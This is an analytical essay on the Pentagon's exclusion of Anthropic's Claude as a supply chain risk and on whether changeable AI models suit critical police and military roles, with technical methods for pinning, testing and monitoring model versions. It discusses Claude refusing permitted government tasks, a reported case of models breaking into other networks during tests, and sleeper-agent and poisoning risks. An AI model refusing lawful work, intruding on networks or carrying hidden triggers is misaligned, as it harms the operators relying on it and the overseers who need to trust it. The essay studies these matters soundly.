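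The judges had been cautious from the start, refusing in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the ruling quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

On 25 September the judges ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. By this reasoning, the Pentagon was not guessing about what Anthropic might do in the future. RedState reports that Katsas called the manipulation a "certainty" but wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The majority found that section 4713's definition of a supply chain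 risk does not require a bad motive.

The majority also concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even though the company cannot access a model after delivery, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq. A refusal learned in training is already in the model's weights, so it can take effect without anyone at Anthropic intervening.

The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract. The word "might" suggests that the judges were also worried about future versions of Claude, since it fits those better than the version already installed.

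| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Kind of conduct | Covert sabotage or subversion | Any manipulation, including open training |
| Access after delivery | Anthropic has none | Not necessary |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
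| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

Most of these differences follow from the wording of the two laws, and Katsas said that both rulings could stand. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. On the same basic facts, Lin saw retaliation, while the majority in Washington saw an ordinary failure to agree on terms. They also disagreed about whether advance notice would have mattered. The Washington judges accepted that the Pentagon had skipped the notice that section 4713 requires, but held that this made no difference to the outcome. Lin thought a chance to reply might well have changed the decision.

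The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Lin's order still blocks the broader measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still going on in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Open refusals and hidden ones

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the word "manipulate" to cover a supplier like Anthropic. She wrote that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost of an American news story. At the hearing in May, she had said she could not see any evidence of malice by the company, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court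 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The Clearinghouse's summary of the case reverses her position, apparently by omitting the word "not". It describes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk.

Her distinction makes sense for models that can change. Customers can give a task to another model or a person if they know that a model will refuse it, but they cannot plan around an undisclosed refusal. If the law treats honest and secretive suppliers alike, suppliers have less reason to disclose what their models will not do.

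The majority's view makes sense too, especially to a commander. Suppose an intelligence officer asks a model to summarise an intercepted conversation about an imminent attack, and it declines because the conversation is violent. She loses the same few minutes whether Anthropic trained the model to refuse out of malice, principle or carelessness. Disclosure also helps only if the supplier can describe the refusals accurately, and predicting which of ten thousand requests a trained model will turn down is much harder than writing "no autonomous weapons" in a contract.

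PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, reports that evidence before the D.C. Circuit described how Claude had already refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The refusals look like the ordinary caution of a model trained for the public, since none of these tasks is mass surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic developed Claude Gov to do more of these tasks.

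The California court considered a similar incident from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and the companies supplying the model to fix the problem, and there is no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Lin rightly took this as evidence of good faith, but it also shows that the agency depended on Anthropic's help to get a usable model.

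Katsas's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. According to Mondaq's analysis, ordinary training, safety guardrails and contract limits can all count as manipulation if they might deny or disrupt something the government wants to do. Other AI companies also train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly included what Amodei's leaked message called a "safety layer", though he dismissed it as theatre. If that layer can block anything, it might block a lawful order. The Pentagon would then have grounds to exclude almost any AI supplier, and could choose when to do so.

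The Pentagon's power to exclude suppliers gives it considerable influence over how companies train their models. Some of this influence is proper, since armies have always told suppliers what they want. But a company could remove a safeguard from a military model to avoid being excluded, and nobody outside the company and the Pentagon would know that the model's behaviour had changed or why.

### Who should have the last word

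The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, argued in the institute's response to the California ruling that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". He argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the American people.

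This is the strongest part of the government's case, and it fits Bovens's definition of accountability. Congress can question Hegseth and cut his budget, and voters can remove the president who appointed him, but nobody elected Amodei. If a model's refusal caused a mission to fail, the general in charge would have to explain the failure to a committee, and the people who trained the model probably would not.

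But the argument assumes that officials can be held to account for how they use the model. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because the law had not kept up with the technology. If so, "all lawful uses" would permit things that no legislature had considered. A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for a law on the subject, but it may be the only check until one is passed.

An outside critic, writing on the legal site Lawfare, accepted that Claude raised real questions about a supplier's reliability, but argued that the designation went beyond what the law allowed and that Hegseth's public statements had damaged his own case. The critic found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers, in September 2025.

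Many more outsiders supported Anthropic in Washington. The Clearinghouse lists briefs from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations and a group of Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in a personal capacity, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's risks openly. If they are right, the Pentagon may hear less about faults in the models it uses, because the engineers who know a model best are often the first to notice them.

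Both sides could have avoided much of this by separating the questions in dispute. Whether Anthropic could reach into a classified network was a factual question that engineers from both sides might have settled in an afternoon. Whether tests can detect a hidden change is a technical problem that the Pentagon has with every supplier. The two prohibitions were a policy disagreement, and a buyer who can't agree on terms with a seller usually goes elsewhere. Michael's memo combined all three into a single accusation that Anthropic was untrustworthy.

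### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, which was a bigger change for its staff than most updates would have been. A new version of Claude comes from the same company and usually resembles the old one, but a replacement from another company differs in its training, its phrasing and what it refuses to do. Instructions that staff had refined for Claude may not work as well with the replacement.

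Civilian agencies made the change almost overnight. On 27 February the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on the government's shared AI service. The following Monday, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which should ideally happen before a model is removed. In its documentation, Anthropic promises customers 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but these agencies gave their staff none. Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that restored the status quo, but by then several departments had already removed Claude.

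The Pentagon gave itself more time. Trump and Hegseth both set a limit of six months, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all its systems within 180 days, or by 1 September. By late September the deadline had moved to 30 September. Vincent reported that the department was set to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October.

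Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the government was banning contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. These measures look inconsistent if officials expected sabotage at any moment, but they are what one would expect from an institution that had come to depend on the model. Trump's threat, in his announcement, of civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out suggests the same dependence. Claude's role in at least some systems was evidently close to critical, judged by whether work could continue without it at short notice.

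Six months is long enough to manage a replacement well. Because Claude was still running, the Pentagon could give Claude and its replacements the same tasks and look for regressions, using its usual evaluations with realistic prompts and baseline results. Lin's order describes those evaluations only for Claude, since the case did not concern its competitors, so it contains no evidence that the replacements were compared as carefully.

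The comparison would need to count mistakes as well as refusals. The dispute had made refusals the most prominent fault a military model could have, so a replacement that refused less would look like an obvious improvement. But a model that never refused and made a few more mistakes could leave an analyst worse off. When a model refuses, she sees that she has no summary and reads the intercept herself. If the new model always produces a summary and sometimes gets it wrong, she may not find out, particularly if she has learned from Claude that the difficult cases are the ones where the model declines to answer.

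Many contractors had to find out where they were using Claude. Under the purchasing rules that Mondaq's analysis describes, a company has to consider whether Claude is in the product it delivers, whether its own staff use Claude to carry out the contract, and whether a subcontractor does either. It must make a "reasonable inquiry" before it tells the Pentagon that none of these apply. The ban does not automatically cover the company's unrelated commercial work, but the company should be ready to prove that this work is separate from its Pentagon contract.

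The trade associations told the California court that the government's actions had disrupted members' workflows and that some members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the Pentagon. One Anthropic partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model to serve a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The officials who use that product got a new model because of a dispute over autonomous weapons, though nobody had suggested that the old one performed badly.

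Removing Claude also makes its past work harder to investigate, as happens when a provider retires a model that police have used. By the time of the designation, Claude had been used for intelligence and defence work for about two years. An inquiry into that work would depend on whether the Pentagon had kept the prompts and a working copy of each version of Claude Gov. Anthropic never saw the prompts, so it could not supply any that were missing.

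## Should models that change be kept out of critical roles?

The Pentagon needed about seven months to move its classified work off Claude. One response is that it should never have come to depend on a model that a company could change. The argument for keeping such models out of critical roles has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Institutions that can arrest, watch or kill people must answer for their decisions.
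2. To answer for a decision made with a model, an institution must know which version it used and how that version behaves.
3. Models in use change in ways that neither the institution nor the provider can fully foresee.
4. Once an institution depends on a model, refusing a change is costly.
5. Therefore, these institutions should not give critical roles to models that change.

The first four premises show that a changing model can make an institution less accountable, but the case for a ban also requires a fifth premise, that no less drastic remedy would work.

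### Answering for a decision

Few people reject the first premise outright, though a soldier might say that it cannot fully apply in war. That objection affects only when a commander answers for a decision and to whom. A commander under attack has no time to write out reasons, and an enemy could learn a lot from a public account of how an army picks its targets, but a closed committee can hear secret evidence a year later if someone has kept it.

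The second premise is easier to attack. Courts hold police officers to account without knowing how their brains work, and officers also change as they get tired, retrain and retire. New commanders take over, and parliaments amend the law. If institutions can cope with all this, they might cope with a new version of a model.

Hatherley's reply about the pathologist applies here too, because a lawyer can ask an officer why he acted differently in April than in March. New laws and new commanders are just as visible, but an update to a model may come without a stated date or reason.

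Models also make different mistakes from people. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI systems fail in ways "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human failures. A sergeant who checks a recruit's notes knows to look for wrong times and misspelt names, but she may not think to check whether a model has fluently described a search that never took place. After the model is updated, she may need to look for different errors.

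Khlaaf and West go further and reject human performance as a benchmark for military AI. This seems too strict for work that people would otherwise do. If analysts missed one threat in ten and a model missed one in twenty, the difference would matter to the soldiers at risk, even if the model's mistakes were strange.

The second premise can also be too strict. Vagle argues that accountability for harmful technology requires knowledge of its inner workings, as with anti-lock brakes or aircraft electronics. Current face-matching and language models would fail that standard even if they never changed. The argument about updates requires only a record of which version ran and a measured error rate for that version on similar work. An institution can have both without understanding how the model works, as long as the version stays in use long enough to be measured.

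### Whether a model has to change

The third premise is not true of every model. A force that holds a model's weights can run the same version for ten years, and Anthropic said it could not alter Claude Gov after delivery. The D.C. Circuit still thought it mattered that the company could in theory push updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On a hosted service, a customer who pins a version usually only delays the change.

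But dataset shift can make an unchanged model worse too, for instance when an enemy adopts a new type of vehicle.

An unchanged model also keeps its security flaws. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, warn that attackers can plant harmful examples in web pages that companies gather training data from. A model may also contain a "sleeper agent", a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. An army that discovers one in a frozen model has to repair, replace or stop using the model. The Federation of American Scientists says that classified networks might reduce the security risks of AI agents but would not remove them.

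An institution therefore cannot avoid change altogether, but it may be able to choose when to change and how much to test first. The amount of testing depends on how reliable the model has to be. Khlaaf and West cite the safety integrity levels that engineers use for critical equipment. At the lowest level, a system may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, compared with 0.001% to 0.01% at the highest.

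Suppose an army wants to show, by testing alone, that a model's failure rate is below p. If the model passes n independent and realistic tests without a single failure, the army can be 95% confident once

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This is roughly n = 3 ÷ p. The army needs 29 tests to show that the failure rate is below 10%, 299 to show that it is below 1%, and nearly 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. If the model fails any of them, the army needs more tests.

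Since adjusting a model for one task may affect how it performs others, an update can force the army to start testing again. Retesting is manageable if the tool is allowed to be wrong one time in ten, but much harder if it must almost never be wrong, especially when a new version arrives every two months.

### What it costs to refuse

The Pentagon's account supports the fourth premise. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model cleared for the Pentagon's classified work. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that after the raid that captured Maduro, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, realised that an outage or a refusal in the next such operation could put troops at risk and that the department had no alternative.

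Michael concluded that he needed several suppliers on the same terms, for redundancy. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. This is a good objection to the fourth premise, because it suggests that a buyer with enough money can ensure that a refusal does it little harm.

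Police can sometimes refuse to use a system too, as Essex Police did in March 2026 when it stopped using live facial recognition over concerns about accuracy and bias. The force later revised its procedures and said it was confident operations could resume, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

Essex could pause because its officers had other ways to look for wanted people, and the Pentagon needed Claude to keep running while it moved its work elsewhere. Neither case shows that refusal generally causes little disruption. A second supplier helps only if staff have already tested its model on the same tasks. The fourth premise is true wherever there is no tested fallback, and most critical roles lack one almost by definition.

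Refusing AI altogether also has drawbacks. Michael told reporters that a hypersonic missile from China might leave 90 seconds to respond, which may not be enough time for a person, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’*. He also said that AI could let an analyst who now reviews 1,000 satellite images cover a million.

The missile example is a good argument for automation, but a weak one for using a general-purpose model that its supplier replaces every few months. Pentagon staff used GenAI.mil for tasks such as writing job descriptions, which a missile defence system does not need to do. A narrower system could go through its 30,000 tests, stay in service for years, and be tested again when the threat changed. The satellite image example is a better argument for the models in dispute, because no army can hire a thousand times as many analysts. But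 nobody can check a million images by hand, so analysts have to rely on a measured error rate, which may no longer be accurate after an update.

In policing, the benefits are harder to establish. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. Hampshire's force scanned 406,001 faces over a year and made 26 arrests, or one for every 15,600 faces. Suffolk reported four arrests from three operations in August 2026, but two of them came during a deployment that produced no facial recognition alerts. These arrest counts do not show what a force would lose without the system, because officers would have found some of the people anyway.

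Results for report drafting vary as well. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, cut their writing time by 67% with Draft One, according to Police1's *AI in Policing*, a press release. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried the same product, found no significant time savings and decided not to use it. Vagle cites a 2024 study by Ian Adams and colleagues that also found no improvement in writing speed. If a drafting tool would not save a department time, the department loses little by refusing to use it.

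A general ban is hard to defend because the harm from doing without AI depends on the role. In some roles, people might die or a great deal of intelligence might go unread, while in others almost nothing would be lost.

### Faults that a frozen model would share

Many objections to AI in policing and war would apply even if the models never changed. The table separates these objections from the problems that updates add.

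| Fault | In a model that never changes | What an update can add |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The same mistakes recur | Old error rates no longer apply |
| Bias | The same groups suffer most | The burden moves to another group |
| Over-trust | Users accept answers unchecked | Careful users check the wrong cases |
| Opacity | Nobody can explain an answer | Nobody can explain why it changed |
| Security | Known flaws stay open | A repair brings a new flaw |

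Freezing a model can make some faults worse. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, describes what Laurie Blank of Emory University calls "temporal accountability collapse". People may misclassify civilians and combatants while a targeting model is being trained, years before a strike. By the time someone dies, it is very hard to connect the death to that mistake. The gap between the two grows the longer an army keeps the same model.

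Freezing every model an army owns would not end over-trust either, because officers could still approve whatever appears on the screen. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep its users alert, or even monitoring how AI affected them. A former senior military official suggested that the speed of deployment might be the reason.

Confusing bias with unpredictable changes leads to the wrong remedy. Stopping all updates does not remove bias, and releasing a more accurate version does not answer complaints about unpredictable changes. Vagle writes that many police leaders ignore wrongful arrests or treat them as a temporary problem that the next AI tool will soon fix. A particular tool might fix the problem, but police leaders will not know until someone tests it.

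### Who objects, and on what grounds

Few participants in this debate base their case on updates. Khlaaf's main objection is that generative AI is too inaccurate for war. She argues that these models make things up because of how they work, and that they cope badly with situations unlike their training data. She writes that they are often only about 50% accurate, but does not specify the task or the model. Accuracy varies so much between tasks and versions that a single figure cannot show whether a model is fit for a particular job.

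More generally, she and West want developers to produce a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Aviation regulators similarly approve particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. A good score on general tests therefore does not show that a language model is fit to select targets.

A safety case also needs a limit on acceptable risk, and Khlaaf and West want democratic institutions, not AI companies, to set it. They cite Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, who proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. No government body has agreed on an equivalent for AI.

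All of this applies even to models that never change, but it also affects updates. If a safety case describes one version, the next version needs a new or revised case. Khlaaf and colleagues also want military systems to be traceable, with a record of every component, dataset and person involved in development. They suggest that armed forces may need models not built on commercial ones, though they concede such models would still be inaccurate and open to some attacks.

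Anthropic's two refusals are not based on concern about updates either. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objects to mass domestic surveillance because it is incompatible with democratic values. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, but objects to them now because today's models are not reliable enough. An update that made models reliable enough could end this second objection, whereas anyone worried about change would want to test the update before trusting it.

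Khlaaf thinks Anthropic's distinction is superficial. She argues that a model too unreliable to choose targets alone is also too unreliable to recommend them to a person, who will tend to accept its suggestions. She is probably right about an officer who approves a target every few minutes, but her argument is weaker for an analyst who has a day and three other sources to check a recommendation.

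She has also questioned whether AI companies should help the Pentagon design safeguards. The Intercept (2026) reports that she pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests.

In a Pentagon contest for drone software, OpenAI offered to turn spoken commands into digital instructions but not to control drones, integrate weapons or select targets, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). This limit also depends on the model's role, not on whether the model changes.

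The Pentagon's main argument, which Michael made to DefenseScoop, is that Congress, the president and government agencies set the rules on surveillance and weapons, and that a company has no right to add its own. Anthropic agrees that operational decisions belong to the military but says its two exceptions concern broad areas of use.

Yet the Pentagon has also used updates as an argument more directly than anyone else, saying it fears that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude. By November Michael was giving a simpler reason. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic describes.

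Police forces mostly base their case on benefits. A Suffolk sergeant, Anthony Welford, said that live facial recognition helps officers find wanted people, protect vulnerable people and make better use of their time.

Most civil liberties groups object to the surveillance itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Liberty, Big Brother Watch and others asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its planned use of live facial recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has criticised software that flags drivers whose journeys look suspicious (Tom's Hardware, *Police reportedly pulling motorists over*). ACLU analyst Jay Stanley expects such systems to catch far more innocent people than criminals. Preventing changes to either system would not address these groups' objection, because they do not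 want the police to scan or track everyone at all.

Liberty, a British civil liberties group, comes closest to the argument from updates. Its *Demand Limits on Police AI* includes the rule "If you can't audit it, you can't use it". It also calls for independent tests before a system is used, continuous monitoring afterwards, and a ban on systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory. These rules would allow a changing model if the police could keep track of it.

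A product's purpose can also change. In *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Bondank (2026) complains that Flock, an American camera company, promised to read licence plates but built surveillance that can track dissenters. A town that approved the plate reader might never have approved the broader surveillance. This is an objection to updates in a broad sense, and testing the plate reader's accuracy would not have addressed it.

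### Why stability is not enough

If engineers solved all these technical problems, the model would never change without permission, would almost never make a mistake and would do exactly what officials told it to do. The third premise would then no longer apply, but the model could still be dangerous because of what officials might ask it to do.

For example, they might want a list of everyone who attended three particular protests, with their friends, jobs and movements. Amodei points out that the American government can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could automatically combine these records into a picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. Without AI, a project of that size would need a large staff, some of whom might object, resign or tell a journalist, while a perfectly obedient model would produce the list.

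The same worry applies to military work. If 20 people can do the work of a targeting cell that once needed 2,000, far fewer people might notice an unlawful order and refuse it. Amodei argues that autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to show the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day.

Human refusal is an unreliable check because most people obey orders and some refuse for bad reasons. An officer who does not take domestic violence seriously may fail to act on a complaint that a consistent system would have marked as urgent. Such a system helps prevent neglect and favouritism, but it also carries out harmful orders more reliably than people would.

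Developers could instead train models to refuse unlawful orders. But a company would then decide what the model refuses, and the next version of the model could drop the refusal without the public knowing. Unlike a soldier who refuses an order, a model cannot testify in court or be punished. The Pentagon also worries that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, a concern the D.C. Circuit accepted as reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

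People at the supplier can also refuse. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 after the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Ma quotes her as saying that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation. One resignation does not stop a contract, but she gave her reasons publicly, so others could judge them.

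An institution can explain its actions more easily if its model stays the same, but that does not give it the right to take those actions. Software that flags innocent drivers would be just as objectionable if it had flagged them the same way for ten years.

### What follows for different roles

The argument does not justify keeping models that change out of ordinary office work. If an update makes GenAI.mil write worse memos, staff will notice and can write their own. Closing the old tool, as the Pentagon did with its policy search, calls for more care from managers.

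When a model helps to produce evidence, such as an arrest report or a summary of an interview, the first two premises are enough to justify a firm rule. A police force should not use the model in a case that may reach court unless it can identify the version it used and produce the model's original draft. This rule still allows the model to change between cases.

Face matching and the sorting of satellite images produce leads for people to check. A changing model is acceptable for this work if the force using it controls when the change happens, tests the new version at the settings it will use, and tells operators what is different. The force should also keep enough people who can do the work without the model. Otherwise, leads are acted on without being properly checked, as apparently happened in Angela Lipps's case.

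The argument for keeping changeable models out is strongest when the role is choosing targets at high speed. Officers have little time to check each answer, the harm is irreversible, and the staff who used to do the work have gone. An army should not use a model in this role if the provider can alter it remotely. A fixed version would avoid that problem, but the army would still have to show that the version is reliable enough, and Khlaaf doubts that current models are. If the required failure rate is so low that testing for it would take longer than the version stays in service, the army should not use that version either.

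A fully autonomous weapon has no human operator to catch mistakes introduced by an update, so every new version would need the full set of tests before use. The main objection to mass surveillance is that a government has no right to watch the whole population, which would hold even if the model never changed or made mistakes.

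## Technical ways to keep behaviour stable and checkable

A police force that wants to decide when its model changes must first lock the version it uses. It can then test each replacement before accepting it, watch for unannounced changes, and keep records that an inspector can check years later.

### Fixing the version

Pinning a snapshot is the easiest way to keep software on one version of a model. The force or its supplier replaces the model's alias in the software with the identifier of one dated version, which may take only minutes. The force then relies on the provider to keep serving the same model under that identifier, and it cannot tell from the identifier alone whether the provider is doing so.

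A hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, is better evidence. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit in one weight gives a completely different one. A force that records the hash of the version it tested can calculate it again a year later to check whether the file has changed.

Replicate, a company that hosts models for other businesses, identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available by their hashes. This shows that a commercial service can do so, though Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other companies they studied. A customer who calls a model over a network never sees the file and has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. Abraham and Bucknall therefore go a little too far in treating a matching hash as proof that the customer is getting the identical version.

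A force that holds the weights can calculate the hash itself. It should also hash the instructions, filters, settings and software around the model, because these can change the model's behaviour while its weights stay the same, as happened with Grok in July 2025. A force cannot freeze everything. If an assistant searches case files that grow every day, the force would have to record which documents each search returned.

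### Why the same version can give different answers

Some services let customers set a "seed", which sounds as if it should make an output repeatable. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

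P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called temperature. Lowering it makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and at zero the software picks that token. A seed fixes the random numbers the software uses to choose a token.

Neither setting keeps the same model in service, so the same seed may produce a different text after an update. The scores can also vary when the model hasn't changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that a server processes many customers' requests together, and the other requests in the batch can slightly affect the result. A repeated request may also go to a different chip. When the researchers repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the probabilities fluctuated around an average.

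These fluctuations are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can make the model pick a different one, and everything after it can differ too. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, have proposed software that removes the effect of the batch. A force running its own model could use it to make reruns match the original output much more closely.

### Testing a new version before accepting it

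Pinning gives a force time to test the next version. Chishti and colleagues propose that the customer write down what the model must do ("production contracts"), sort the tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and block any version that fails in any category (a "compatibility gate"). In their example, a tool that writes code must pass more than 95% of its database tests, follow the required format every time and commit no security violations.

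The table applies this to an invented tool that summarises complaints for detectives.

| What the summary must do | Tests | Needed to pass | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get names, dates and places right | 1,000 | 95% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Include every threat to kill | 300 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Fit the records system's format | 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gate blocks the new version because it left three threats to kill out of its summaries, and a detective who reads only the summary would not know about them. A buyer who looked only at the total would install this version, because it passes 98.1% of the 1,500 tests, compared with 97.0% for the old one.

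After blocking a version, the force can rewrite its instructions to the model, change how officers use the summaries or switch to a fallback, then run the tests again. It should run each test several times and record the model's identifier and the time with every result.

The weakest part of this method is the choice of tests. Programmers have systematic ways to check how much of a program their tests cover, but Chishti and colleagues know of no equivalent for requests in ordinary language. They wrote their tests by guessing what might go wrong. They also chose their thresholds by intuition, and a poorly chosen threshold can block good versions or let bad ones through. A gate also requires an old version to fall back on. If the force calls the model through an alias, officers may already be using the new version when the tests begin.

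Running the two versions side by side can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. The force sends real requests to both for a few weeks but shows officers only the old version's answers. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests measuring how often the two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person:

D = number of requests with different outcomes ÷ number of requests

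If the old version refuses 20 of 500 requests and the new one refuses 20 different ones, both refuse 4% of the time, so comparing refusal rates would show no change. But D, the share of requests on which the two versions differ, is 40 ÷ 500, or 8%, and staff can read those 40 cases to decide which version was right. As with the compatibility score, the force should first run the old version twice on the same requests and compare the results.

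D does not detect when a summary has become less accurate, because both versions count as answering. *RADE* therefore pairs it with tests of correctness and recommends using both a permanent set of tests and a fresh set that reflects new conditions. Running the two versions side by side takes roughly twice as much computing, and a force has to let the new version process real case files before deciding to trust it.

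### Detecting a change nobody announced

Testing only new releases misses any changes a provider makes between them. Customers could repeating the whole test suite every day to catch them, but this would soon become expensive. One project that ran standard tests on five hosted models four times a day stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a much cheaper method for detecting model changes that needs only the text of the model's answers. It uses prompts, called border inputs, that leave the model almost exactly tied between two first words, so that even at temperature zero it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which the model gives the same word every time.

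To find border inputs, a tester sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. For most of the services studied, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The tester then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to establish how the model normally responds. For each later check, the tester sends the same five prompts three times each, or 15 requests in all.

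Three samples per prompt are very few. If an unchanged model chooses between two words with equal probability, it will give the same word all three times in 2 × (1/2)³, or a quarter, of checks. A tester who treated this result on any one prompt as a sign of change would often get false alarms. The chance of it happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, but waiting for all five would miss changes that break only some of the ties. The tester has to choose a threshold between these extremes.

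Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine small open-weight models that they had deliberately altered. It scored 0.9 on AUC, a common measure of detection, which means it would rate a random altered model as more suspicious than a random unaltered one 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At that cost, the next-best method that also used only text scored 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

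They also checked 53 commercial endpoints, the addresses where companies serve particular models, once a day for 23 days. To avoid false alarms, they counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight. One matched a public notice from Together AI that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Nothing directly confirms the other seven. In a wider search, they could not find usable border inputs at about a fifth of endpoints. The method also fails when a service hides the model's reasoning.

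B3IT is good at detecting changes to the weights, but because its prompts are single tokens, it could easily miss a new filter that blocks only violent material. It can also raise an alarm over a harmless change in the server's software. An alarm is therefore a reason to run the acceptance tests again.

Some services return the probabilities of possible tokens as well as text, which makes small changes easier to detect. Chauvin and colleagues used these probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 involved open-weight models. A police supplier that rents an open-weight model from a host may therefore get a less stable model than it would expect from the published weights. When the researchers asked some of the companies what had happened, two said they could not share details and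 two did not reply.

Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints in a wider survey returned these probabilities. Providers can also make such monitoring harder. Chauvin and colleagues had been requesting one token of output, but in September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 for requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers.

### Checking what a middleman supplies

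A force that buys a model through a middleman may also want to check that it is getting the model it paid for. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model to pick a number, letter or colour from a list. Models differ in which options they tend to pick, so the pattern of choices can identify them. The tester first collects 5,000 answers from the official service, then sends 250 requests to the middleman and compares the patterns. Each check cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis.

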